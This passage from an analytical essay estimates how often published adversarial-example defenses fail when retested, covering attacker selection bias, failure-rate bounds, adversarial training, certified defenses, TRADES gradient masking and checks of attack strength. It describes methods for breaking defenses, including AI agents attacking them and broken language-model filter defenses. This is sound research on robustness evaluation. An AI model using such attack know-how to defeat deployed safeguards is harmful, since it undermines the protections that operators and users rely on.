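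The most labor-intensive part was the work people did before the agents started. Carlini and colleagues spent a "few hours" on each of the 211 papers. Assuming three hours each, that is about 630 hours, or four months of full-time work, to produce 46 usable papers. The agents were not given the other 1,600 or so papers. A current agent might be able to repair old code or rebuild a defense from its description, but nobody appears to have measured how often that works.

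Someone would also have to check each apparent break, confirming that the program under attack matches the published defense and that the attack stays within the threat model the paper claimed. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues did this by asking the defenses' authors. An automated run over the whole literature could produce hundreds of cases to check at once, many involving defenses whose authors stopped working on the subject years ago.

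## Which defenses get attacked and which results get published

Outsiders have retested between 5% and 11% of published defenses, and they did not choose those defenses at random. The failure rate among tested defenses is therefore subject to a selection effect. It is too high for the literature as a whole if attackers tend to pick defenses that are going to fail, and too low if they tend to pick the better ones.

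A defense with no known break may never have been attacked, so assuming that it has withstood attack is survivorship bias.

### Unbroken or untested

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) tests two recent defenses that nobody had yet broken. The test turns the defended model into a two-class classifier built so that every test image has at least one adversarial example. An evaluator then runs the attack from the defense's own paper, which ought to find most of these examples. For a defense by Sarkar et al., the attack succeeded on 4% of images. This is strong evidence that the attack was weak and the claimed accuracy too high, though it doesn't measure the defense's true robustness. Nobody had examined the defense closely before, so the lack of a published break was not evidence that it was robust.

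Survivorship bias can spread from one paper to the next. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide that many defenses build on earlier work that attackers have since completely broken. They also ask researchers comparing a new defense with an old one to use the old one's accuracy under the strongest known attack, because the published figure may be wrong.

Because outsiders test so few defenses, an unbroken defense is only slightly more likely than any other to have true claims. Suppose that 80 of every 100 defenses have false claims, and that outsiders test 5 of the 100 at random and always detect a false claim. On average they break 4. Of the 96 defenses left unbroken, 76 still have false claims, which is 79%, down from 80% before testing. If outsiders had tested half of the defenses, the share would have dropped to 67%.

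Recent defenses may have had even less scrutiny than older ones. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said the papers he co-authored had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers combined. He also said he had spent little of the previous year breaking particular defenses, and recalled about two such papers. If one person does so much of the testing, a change in his interests can make new defenses look more durable than old ones.

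### Choices that make the failure rate too high

Attackers may choose papers that already look wrong. The paper on Sabre, the 2024 security-conference defense, reported an impossible accuracy, and Carlini said in the interview that breaking the defense took him an hour or two. He writes that defenses with serious flaws in their evaluations are usually easy to break. An attacker who looks for such flaws will find more failures per week than one who picks papers at random.

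Testing only one defense per idea also raises the measured failure rate, because the many versions of adversarial training are tested only once. Suppose there are 40 defenses, of which 20 are versions of adversarial training that hold up and 20 are unrelated ideas that fail. The true failure rate is 50%, but an attacker who tests one defense per idea breaks 20 of 21, a failure rate of 95%.

The retests show a difference in that direction. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study, which included many versions of adversarial training, found that robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 13 of 49 models without randomness, or 27%. Tramèr and colleagues tested one defense per idea and broke all thirteen. Part of the difference arises because AutoAttack is weaker than an attack designed for a particular defense, but the mix of defenses probably accounts for much of it. Carlini and colleagues used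 a similar one-per-idea rule in the 2025 benchmark. This rule saves an attacker's time, but a count of published claims would have to include every version.

Leaving out certified defenses has a similar effect. Athalye and colleagues excluded two from their ICLR 2018 study and broke 7 of the 9 defenses they tested, or 78%. If both certified defenses hold, the rate across all eleven is 64%. The 2025 retest of language-model defenses also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which would probably have held.

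The effect of unpublished failed attacks is the hardest to measure. If a team attacks 20 defenses, breaks 13 and writes up only those 13, readers see a failure rate of 100% when the team found 65%. Carlini describes a bias against negative results for researchers who break their own defenses, and it applies just as much to attackers who fail to break someone else's. The failed attacks on adversarial training in 2018 were published partly because they were part of a larger study that had seven successes to report.

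### Choices that make the failure rate too low

Carlini and colleagues write in the benchmark paper that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a "research contribution", so published attacks tend to cover many defenses at once. Carlini still writes up single breaks. After breaking the CCS 2020 defense, he wrote a short paper, posted it online and moved on, as he says he typically does. Other people may not write up theirs, and in the interview he said that "the people who know it's easy are not going to write the papers".

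Attackers also ignore most weak preprints, which Carlini says have obvious flaws and never get accepted. If he is right about the flaws, the counts leave out a large group of defenses with a high failure rate.

Attackers sometimes test preprints. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports an attack that left one preprint's defense with very little robustness. The defense mostly combined ideas that had failed before, such as random changes to the input and processing modelled on biological vision. But a preprint that gets a whole paper written about it is unlikely to be typical of preprints that get little attention.

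### Choices that could push either way

Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers from three leading conferences because reviewers had judged them interesting and sound. If reviewers can recognize a sound defense, accepted papers should fail less often than rejected ones, but Carlini thinks acceptance may work against sound papers. His impression in 2020 was that conferences accepted a defense only if its paper claimed that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and he considered basically any such claim false. He knew of good papers with narrower claims that conferences never accepted.

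The conference record doesn't entirely support him. ICLR 2018 accepted the cascade adversarial training paper, which claimed only 16% robust accuracy at a small perturbation budget, and that claim held up when retested. One paper can't show how often conferences accept such modest results, though, and nobody seems to have compared failure rates for accepted and rejected defenses.

The need for working code could also distort the failure rate in either direction. Researchers who publish their code may have tested their defenses more carefully, so those defenses may fail less often. But public code also makes false claims easier to expose. The ICLR 2018 study allows a small comparison between defenses with and without complete public code, because the attackers tested every eligible defense.

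| ICLR 2018 defenses | Tested | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete code available | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| No complete code | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The two rates are almost equal, though with nine papers only a very large difference would have shown up. The attackers rebuilt the defenses that had no complete code, which is often impractical in larger studies. The 2025 benchmark left out 165 papers because their code would not run, and nobody knows how often those papers' claims are false.

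### Do untested defenses fail more often or less often?

One could argue from these effects that untested defenses fail at least as often as tested ones. The thirteen papers from 2020 were accepted at leading conferences and had available code, and ten of them included an adaptive attack. If defenses from papers like these all fail, there seems little reason to expect better from a preprint with no code, no reviewers and a weaker evaluation.

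The attackers also picked some of the thirteen defenses because they looked strong. They expected the Max-Mahalanobis loss to be strong because it improved on an earlier defense, and they chose ensemble diversity because it looked like one of the strongest defenses that combine several models. Their attacks reduced both to 0.5% accuracy or less. They had also expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold, but it lost about a third of its claimed accuracy in one version and more in the other.

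The opposite argument is that attackers pick likely failures, so the rate among tested papers is too high. Attackers have limited time and need results they can publish. They have also seen dozens of defenses fail and can often tell from a paper's own figures that something is wrong. In at least seven of the thirteen papers from 2020, Tramèr and colleagues point to results that should have worried a careful reader. For example:

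- The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey.
- The sparse Fourier transform paper claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit.
- The speech detector's authors let an attacker change a recording without limit, and the attack still sometimes failed.

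Tramèr and colleagues do not give these oddities as reasons for choosing the papers. They say, for instance, that they chose the speech detector because it was the only defense they had seen at these conferences that did not deal with image classification. But researchers who read a paper closely enough to find it interesting may also have noticed its strange numbers.

They had a rule against dropping results, so they published every one, even for defenses that turned out to fail in similar ways and that their one-per-idea rule would have excluded. This settles part of the dispute, because the thirteen are not the successes from a longer list of attempts. The initial selection may still have been unrepresentative.

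Studies in which the attackers did not pick individual targets give better evidence. Carlini and Wagner covered the first seven papers on detection in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper at ICLR 2018. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) covered both white-box defenses at that computer-vision conference, pixel deflection and the guided denoiser. Athalye and Carlini used only existing techniques to cut both defenses to 0% accuracy on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, stricter than the budgets in the original papers.

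| Group | Papers | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| First detection papers, 2017 | 7 | 7 |
| ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| CVPR 2018 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 16 |

In total, 16 of the 18 papers failed (89%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 97%). The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, so attackers broke every defense based on another idea even when they could not pick their targets. For those defenses, picking likely failures can't have raised the failure rate much, because the rate was already close to 100% without it.

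The eighteen papers are limited evidence because they date from 2017 and 2018, when fewer authors tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, and because the attackers still chose which conferences to study. The 2017 count also uses a broad definition of a break.

Attackers can also be wrong about which ideas are hopeless. The 2024 paper on the ensemble defense notes that standard adversarial training and a faster version of it revived ideas that earlier researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. The paper still calls for strong evidence for any new defense that resembles failed ones, which seems fair, but an attacker who never tests such defenses would miss an exception.

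On balance, the evidence suggests that attackers skew the measured failure rate less by choosing flawed papers than by leaving out certain kinds of defense. A new kind of defense without a certificate probably fails about as often as the defenses that were retested. The rate for all published defenses could be much lower, depending on how many are versions of adversarial training or come with certificates.

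### What thirteen out of thirteen would show

If the thirteen defenses from 2020 were a random sample, they would put a firm floor under the failure rate. With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance that thirteen randomly chosen defenses all fail is $p^{13}$. That is 25% if $p$ is 90%, but only about one in 8,000 if $p$ is 50%. The usual 95% lower bound is the rate at which the result would have had a 5% chance of happening:

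$$p^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.79.$$

So a random sample would support the claim that at least 79% of such defenses fail. (The Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation, gives 77%.)

But the attackers did not draw a random sample, so the 79% applies only to defenses chosen the way they chose theirs. To see how much this could matter, suppose attackers are $w$ times as likely to choose a defense that will fail as one that will hold. The share of failures among the defenses they choose is then

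$$\frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}.$$

If half of all defenses fail and attackers are four times as likely to choose a failing one, the share of attacked defenses that fail is 2/2.5, or 80%. The next table gives the value of $w$ that raises this share to 79%, where thirteen straight breaks have a 5% chance of happening.

| True failure rate | How many times likelier attackers must be to choose a failing defense |
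|---|---|
| 79% | 1 (no preference) |
| 50% | About 4 |
| 25% | About 12 |
| 10% | About 35 |

A true failure rate of 10% is hard to believe, because attackers would need to be extremely good at spotting failures, and these attackers misjudged several of the defenses they expected to be strong. A rate of 50% is much easier to believe, because it would require only a fourfold preference for defenses that fail. That preference could come entirely from passing over most versions of adversarial training, without any skill at spotting bad papers.

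### Limits that need no assumption about selection

Some conclusions hold whatever the attackers' reasons for choosing a defense. Let $N$ be the number of defenses in the group of interest, $n$ the number tested and $k$ the number broken. The failure rate is lowest if every untested defense is sound, and highest if every untested defense fails. It therefore lies between

$$\frac{k}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k + N - n}{N}.$$

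The gap between these limits is $(N-n)/N$, the share of defenses that nobody tested. It doesn't depend on how many of the tested ones failed.

| Group | Defenses ($N$) | Tested ($n$) | Broken ($k$) | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 58% | 83% |
| Whole literature, 2015 to 2025 | 1,652 | About 85 | 55 | 3% | 98% |

For ICLR 2018, the limits on the failure rate are narrow enough to be useful. Counting 13 papers instead of 12 would barely change them, to 54% and 85%. If the robustness proofs in two of the untested papers are correct, only the black-box defense remains in doubt, and the failure rate is between 58% and 67%.

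The limits exclude almost no failure rate for the literature as a whole. Many of the 1,652 papers may not propose defenses, but halving the total only changes the limits to 7% and 96%. The upper limit could be higher, because the calculation counts the 30 or so tested defenses that survived as sound, and a better attack could break some of them.

Narrowing the range for the whole literature requires an assumption about the untested papers. About 65% of the tested papers failed (55 of 85). If untested defenses fail at least as often, the overall rate is between 65% and 98%. If they fail at most as often, it is between 3% and 65%. The two arguments about attackers' choices lead to these different ranges, and the counts alone can't show which argument is right.

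### The study that would settle it

A study of randomly sampled defenses would replace those assumptions with data, but nobody seems to have published one. The 2025 benchmark comes closest, but its curators kept only distinct defenses whose code they could run, and the success rate of AI agents is weak evidence of how many of the defenses are sound.

A team doing it properly would have to settle several things before attacking anything:

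- **The list.** The team would fix a period and list every paper from it, then draw papers at random and discard those that turn out not to propose a defense. Every version of adversarial training and every certified defense would stay in.
- **The criterion.** For each paper, the team would write down the claim, the threat model and the fall in accuracy that would count as a break.
- **The effort.** Each defense would get the same minimum amount of work, so that the team couldn't give up early on the ones that looked strong. A separate team would attack some of the survivors to estimate how many false claims the first team had missed.
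- **The results.** The team would commit to publishing every outcome, including failed attacks and defenses it couldn't get to run.

The team would need a sample of about 96 defenses for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence if the true rate is near 50%, and somewhat fewer if the rate is much higher or lower. Tramèr and colleagues spent two months on thirteen defenses, so 96 would take a team of that size about 15 months. A margin of 15 points would require 43 defenses, or less than seven months. If about half of the 1,652 papers turn out not to be defenses, the team would have to draw about twice as many papers as it needs defenses.

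Old code could still make the result much less precise. If the team could not run or rebuild a fifth of the sampled defenses, the lowest and highest possible rates would be 20 points apart under the formula above, before counting sampling error. If the same share dropped out as in the benchmark's last stage, the gap would be 78 points, and the random sample would be almost as uninformative as the existing counts. Most of the extra work would therefore go into rebuilding old defenses, and the team would need to check each one's accuracy against the original paper before attacking it.

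## Kinds of defense that have held up

The ICLR 2018 results suggested that adversarial training holds up where other kinds of defense fail, but they covered only nine papers. Including the other retests gives a larger comparison.

### Failures by kind

The table sorts the retested papers by their main technique. Each cell gives the number of papers broken out of the number tested, and an asterisk marks cells with fewer than five papers. The 2018 column covers the nine ICLR papers and the two CVPR papers. The AutoAttack column covers the 33 papers in Croce and Hein's main results. It counts a paper as broken if any of its models lost more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy, since nearly all the models lost some. The last column counts each paper once.

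| Kind of defense | Detectors, 2017 | Conferences, 2018 | Conferences, 2020 | AutoAttack study, 2020 | Test-time defenses, 2022 | Each paper once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | 0 of 2* | – | 4 of 20 | – | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Input transformation and purification | – | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2* | 1 of 1* | – | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Detection | 7 of 7 | 1 of 1* | 4 of 4* | – | – | 12 of 12 (100%) |
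| Randomization | – | 2 of 2* | 1 of 1* | 1 of 2* | – | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Changes at test time | – | – | – | – | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Certified defenses | – | – | – | 0 of 2* | – | 0 of 2* |
| New training objectives, network designs and ensembles | – | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | – | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Some papers fit two rows. Random resizing and padding is in the randomization row, though it also transforms the input. Asymmetrical adversarial training is in the detection row because it trains one detector per class, and moving it would change the first row to 5 of 22. The table leaves out defenses that attackers broke one at a time, such as DiffPure and Sabre, because a list of single breaks includes only defenses that failed.

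Attackers broke the defenses in 4 of the 21 papers on adversarial training and in 42 of the 46 uncertified papers based on anything else. The Wilson intervals are 8% to 40% and 80% to 97%, so the difference is too large to be chance, even if the papers are less independent than the formula assumes. The criteria for a break differ between columns, but that doesn't explain the gap. Under the 10-point rule, the test-time row would drop from nine breaks to five, and the rate for the 46 papers would still be 83%. The four test-time defenses that would no longer count as broken had added nothing to the models they started from.

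The rates within the second group are harder to tell apart. Only five papers cover randomization, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. The one randomized defense that held up, an ensemble of noisy networks by Wang et al., had a claimed robust accuracy of 51.48%, which fell to 45.56% on retesting.

Adversarial training has held up even though its published claims were not exact. All 20 papers in the AutoAttack column overstated at least one figure, but most did so only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, the 14 that passed the 10-point rule fell by between 0.3 and 5.7 points, with a median of about 3.

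### The record of adversarial training

Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost two or three points over about eight years, or roughly 4% to 6% of its claimed accuracy. RobustML lists the claim as 46%, and Croce and Hein list it as 47.04%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04% in 2020, and that was still the lowest figure on RobustBench in April 2026. RobustBench records only attacks that people report to it, so a slightly lower figure may exist elsewhere. The group's MNIST model also fell only slightly, from 89.62% to 88.50%.

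Madry's group invited attacks on its MNIST network through a public contest, described on the page *MNIST challenge* (2017). At first the group kept the weights secret and accepted only black-box attacks, the best of which left the network with 92.76% accuracy. It released the weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks in November. The group ran the same contest for CIFAR-10 and released those weights in December 2017 (*CIFAR10 challenge*, 2017).

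#### Variants that claimed too much

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 23 to 40 points for four papers on adversarial training: bilateral adversarial training, adversarial interpolation training, feature scattering and sensible adversarial learning. In Croce and Hein's detailed results, these papers share a warning sign, a large gap between AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR versions of projected gradient descent. The cross-entropy version left 21 to 40 points more accuracy than the DLR version on the five models from these papers. The two versions left nearly the same accuracy on Madry and colleagues' model, and the gap was never more than about 8 points for the other 14 papers on adversarial training.

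So the variants with overstated robustness had made the usual attack less effective, even though they trained on adversarial examples. Adversarial interpolation training kept 71.40% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, but 36.45% under all four attacks. The name "adversarial training" is therefore not a reason to trust a claim that was tested with only one kind of attack.

#### When TRADES hides its gradient

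TRADES, which Zhang et al. published in 2019, is one of the most common forms of adversarial training, and many later methods build on it. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the model's error on the clean image $x$ with label $y$. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far the model's output shifts when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$. TRADES compares the output on the altered image with the model's own output on the clean image, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares it with the correct label.

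In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models with the same settings but different random seeds. Some runs were normal, but others produced gradient masking. The table compares one run of each kind.

| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten steps of projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
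| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

The masked model scores higher on clean images and under the quick attack, but it is only about half as robust. A developer who chose between the two runs using only the first two columns would pick the less robust one.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under the gradient attack was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With β at 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size (the number of images per training step) and learning rate they tried. With β at 6, at most one run in ten was unstable in any of these settings. With β at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability at 128.

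Li and colleagues argue that the training attack pushes the outputs for the clean and altered images apart while training pulls them together, and that the model sometimes learns to make that particular attack fail. In the unstable run they examined closely, the model at times labelled attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen. Some runs recovered without help. For the rest, they propose adding random noise to the training images whenever a measure of the attack's progress shows that it has stopped working.

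This does not refute the original TRADES paper. Zhang et al. claimed 56.43% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack measured 53.08% in 2020, and RobustBench still lists that figure. The problem arises when other people train new models with the method and check them only with a gradient attack. AutoAttack catches it because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

### The record of certified defenses

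A certificate covers one model, one image, one way of measuring change and one budget. Both certified papers in Croce and Hein's study had MNIST models. For the one by Zhang et al. (2020), proofs covered 93.32% of the test images at a budget of 0.3, and the model still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. That leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images on which nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists. The certified figure held, but the paper had also reported 96.38% accuracy under its own attack, and that figure fell by 2.42 points under AutoAttack, as attack-based figures usually do.

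This model was also the most robust of the nine MNIST models in the study, ahead of Madry and colleagues' model at 88.50%, and it labeled 98.38% of clean images correctly. Certification lowers accuracy far more on CIFAR-10, where the method's model has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

Researchers have found three ways around certificates, and only some of what they found contradicts a published claim.

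**Rounding.** Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. If a proof shows that the correct label wins by less than the rounding error, the running network may still pick another label. Researchers have built inputs that exploit this against networks that had passed verification. Such an input contradicts the certificate for that image, but if one of the 3,224 certified CIFAR-10 images turned out to be vulnerable, the proven accuracy would drop by 0.01 percentage points. A verifier that allows for rounding would repair the guarantee.

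The verifier, the program that computes the proofs, can have bugs. Talluri reports that the test suite SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Such bugs are potentially more serious than rounding errors, because one bug could affect every certificate the program has issued. A bug counts as a break of a particular defense only when someone finds an adversarial example within the budget for an image the defense had certified.

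**Changes outside the budget.** An attacker can alter a whole image smoothly, for example in its colours or lighting, by more than the budget allows but without a person noticing. Attackers have used such changes to get a wrong label with a large certificate. The certificate is still correct in that no small change to the *altered* image would change the label. But a deployed system never sees the original image, so its operator can't use a certificate to confirm that the label is right, which seriously limits what certificates are good for.

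Randomized smoothing, a common way to certify large networks, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Because the copies are a random sample, each certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong, so an occasional wrong certificate doesn't mean the defense has failed.

The clean record in the table is based on two papers, and AutoAttack could not have refuted a valid proof. A more useful test would check the proofs and code for errors, but none of the retest studies in the table was designed to do that.

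### How much protection the survivors give

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can therefore change the answer on about one in five of the images the model classifies correctly. RobustBench's best CIFAR-100 model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, so the attacker can change more than two in five of its correct answers. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is only 4/255, the 30 models on the leaderboard average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, according to Bunzel.

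These figures are a large improvement on 44.04%, and the best CIFAR-10 model still uses adversarial training. The gains came mostly from bigger networks and more data, including 300 million synthetic images for the top model.

Defenses that have held up also make more mistakes on clean images. The top robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.3% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from the choice of network. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of those comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

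All of these claims concern one kind of change at one budget. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard for total (straight-line) change, because a model trained against one measure is not necessarily robust under the other. Talluri describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. When each model faced the attack that lowered its accuracy most, accuracy was worse than random guessing. That result depends on the strength of the strongest attacks, and none of the models had been claimed to withstand all of them, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within a paper's budget.

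### Tested harder, or claimed less?

Adversarial training has a good record partly because attackers tried and failed to break the defenses in some papers, and partly because other papers made only modest claims.

The evidence of hard testing is strongest for Madry and colleagues' model and the original TRADES model. In the paper introducing RobustBench, Croce and colleagues say that trying new attacks on these two has become common practice. Both models have faced far more attacks than almost any other defense, and each has lost about 3 points.

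Modest claims explain why cascade adversarial training, with a claimed accuracy under attack of only 16% at a small budget, and the certified CIFAR-10 model held up. They may also explain why Madry and colleagues' 47% held up while variants with claims of 57% to 69% did not. But other kinds of defense failed despite modest claims. Jacobian regularization, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and hidden-space restriction all had claimed accuracies below 33% on CIFAR-10 and kept less than 0.3%. The simplest version of an energy-based classifier by Grathwohl et al. fell from 19.8% to 6.36%.

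A low claim is easy to meet only if the model has some robustness to begin with. Three of these four had almost none.

A better explanation is that adversarial training usually leaves the gradient intact, so the tests in the original papers give nearly correct results. On Madry and colleagues' model, a plain gradient attack available in 2017 gives a result within three points of the best attack known in 2026. On the four variants that failed badly, the plain attack had stopped working. If this is right, whether simple attacks and very different ones give similar results on a new defense matters much more than how the defense is labeled.

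There is less evidence for the many other versions of adversarial training. Most have only one published AutoAttack run, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may by now be overfitted to the two favourite models. Such attacks may miss weaknesses in other models, so a newer variant that has lost only three points has passed an easier test than Madry and colleagues' model did.

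## Estimating whether a new defense will fail

A reader who comes across a new defense usually has a paper, perhaps some code, and no outside test. The record of earlier defenses can turn that into a rough probability of failure. Here a defense fails if a competent retest would take more than 10 percentage points off its claimed robust accuracy or, for a detector, if an informed attacker would get past it. The estimate takes six steps:

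1. Choose a comparison group of earlier defenses of the same kind.
2. Take the group's failure rate, smoothed to allow for its size.
3. Widen the rate into a range, because attackers did not choose their targets at random.
4. Adjust the range for what the paper shows about its own tests.
5. Predict how far accuracy will fall if the claim is false.
6. Write down a date before which the lack of a break counts for nothing.

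### A starting rate from similar defenses

The kind of defense matters most, since attackers have broken about a fifth of the tested papers on adversarial training and about nine-tenths of the uncertified rest. But some kinds have only a handful of tested papers, and a raw rate of 100% from seven papers would imply that an eighth can't succeed. If attackers broke $k$ of $n$ defenses, a safer estimate for the next one is

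$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before looking at the data. If 7 of 7 defenses failed, it gives an estimate of 8/9, or 89%. With no data it gives 50%, and for large groups it hardly changes the observed rate.

To correct for attackers choosing defenses that will fail, I divide the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) by $w$, the factor by which attackers prefer such defenses. I take $w = 4$ as a generous upper limit, because most of the preference that seemed plausible in earlier sections came from attackers passing over versions of adversarial training, and sorting defenses by kind already removes that. For a group in which all 7 attacked defenses were broken, the odds are 8 to 1 without the correction and 2 to 1 with $w = 4$, so the estimated chance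 of failure is between 67% and 89%.

| Kind of defense | Broken, of those tested | Smoothed rate | Rate after dividing the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4 of 21 | 22% | 6% |
| Input transformation and purification | 8 of 8 | 90% | 69% |
| Detection | 12 of 12 | 93% | 76% |
| Randomization | 4 of 5 | 71% | 38% |
| Changes at test time | 9 of 9 | 91% | 71% |
| New objectives, network designs and ensembles | 9 of 12 | 71% | 38% |

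Certified defenses don't belong in this table. Smoothing their 0 of 2 failures gives 25%, but that ignores the proof, and checking the proof and its code is a better way to judge them. For a filter or prompting defense of a language model, smoothing the results for the twelve broken in 2025 gives 13/14, or 93%, but this estimate applies only to attackers who can keep trying.

### Testing the paper's own attack

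Most of what a paper can add to this rate depends on whether its attack was strong enough to find adversarial examples if they existed. Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues designed a direct check for that in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It plants an adversarial example and looks at whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test image and make many randomly altered copies that lie inside the perturbation budget (999 for most defenses), plus one copy at its very edge.
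2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copy in another.
3. Run the paper's own attack on the original image against this two-class network. The edge copy is a valid adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should find it or something like it.
4. Repeat for 512 CIFAR-10 images. The score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs 95% to pass.

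An evaluator also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If the random changes do nearly as well, the planted example was too easy to find and the attack's score means little. Defenses that use a detector need two versions of the test, one in which the planted example evades the detector and one in which the attack has to find an example that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector can pass the first version but should have trouble with the second.

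Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attack failed the test for eleven of them. The 2020 retest also covered thirteen defenses, but only six are in both groups, and the test flagged five of those six.

Nine of the eleven flagged defenses had already been broken. Investigating the low scores of the other two revealed faults in their evaluations. The attack on the defense by Sarkar et al. ran while part of the network was still adjusting to each batch of images. Freezing that part and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score from 4% to 100% and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense, a detector by Yang et al., had been tested with an attack that did not try to evade detection. A new attack that also imitated an ordinary image reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

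The test missed two flawed evaluations. The EMPIR evaluation used a sound attack but aimed it away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this error because it builds a classifier that is always right on the original image, which makes the two labels the same. For feature scattering, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to expose a flaw.

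### Debugging the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside the attack instead of planting a target for it. Their six indicators are:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The attack's error measure changes by 10% or more, on average, across 100 tiny random changes to the input.
- The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that isn't one. Versions of projected gradient descent in four popular software libraries had this bug.
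- The attack was still making progress when it stopped, gaining at least 1% of its total improvement in the last ten steps.
- The attack fooled a stand-in for the defended model but not the model itself.
- The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit.

All but the last two indicators, which require redesigning the attack, point to a fairly mechanical repair, such as more steps or a smooth substitute for the gradient. The table shows the results of such repairs on seven defenses, each tested on 100 images.

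| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | After repairs | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradient unavailable |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Unstable error measure |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable error measure |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Too few steps |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 1% | Too few steps, tiny gradients |
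| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Attack aimed at the model without the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Too few steps, attack stuck among rejected inputs |

The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still set off two indicators, so 9% is probably not the lowest possible figure.

As a control, Pintor and colleagues tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and neither triggered an indicator. But when they tested six other models claimed to be robust, the unlimited attack failed on some images for each model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That label seems to overstate the size of the errors, because one of the six, the model by Carmon et al., lost only 3 points on retest. Even if an unlimited attack gets stuck far from the original image, a limited one may not get stuck near it.

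The unlimited-attack indicator also fires on sound models, so it is weak evidence by itself. The other five indicators fired on all seven flawed evaluations and on none of the eight remaining models. This separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven defenses were included in the study for their known faults. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a clean result on all six indicators shows only that these particular faults are absent.

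### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule says how much a test result should change the estimate:

$$\text{new odds of failure} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and **the values used here are assumptions**. For the planted-example test, I estimate the numerator at 80%, because the test flagged 11 of 13 false claims (12/15 after smoothing). Nobody has measured the denominator, because none of the thirteen claims was true. As a stand-in, I use the stronger attacks that later broke these defenses. Four of those thirteen attacks also scored below the pass mark, which gives 33% (5/15 after smoothing). The ratio is therefore 80/33, or 2.4, for a paper whose attack fails the test, and 20/67, or 0.3, for one whose attack passes.

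The first ratio could well be too low. Some of the four later attacks were probably weak in the way the test suggests, and if so, a good evaluation would fail less than 33% of the time.

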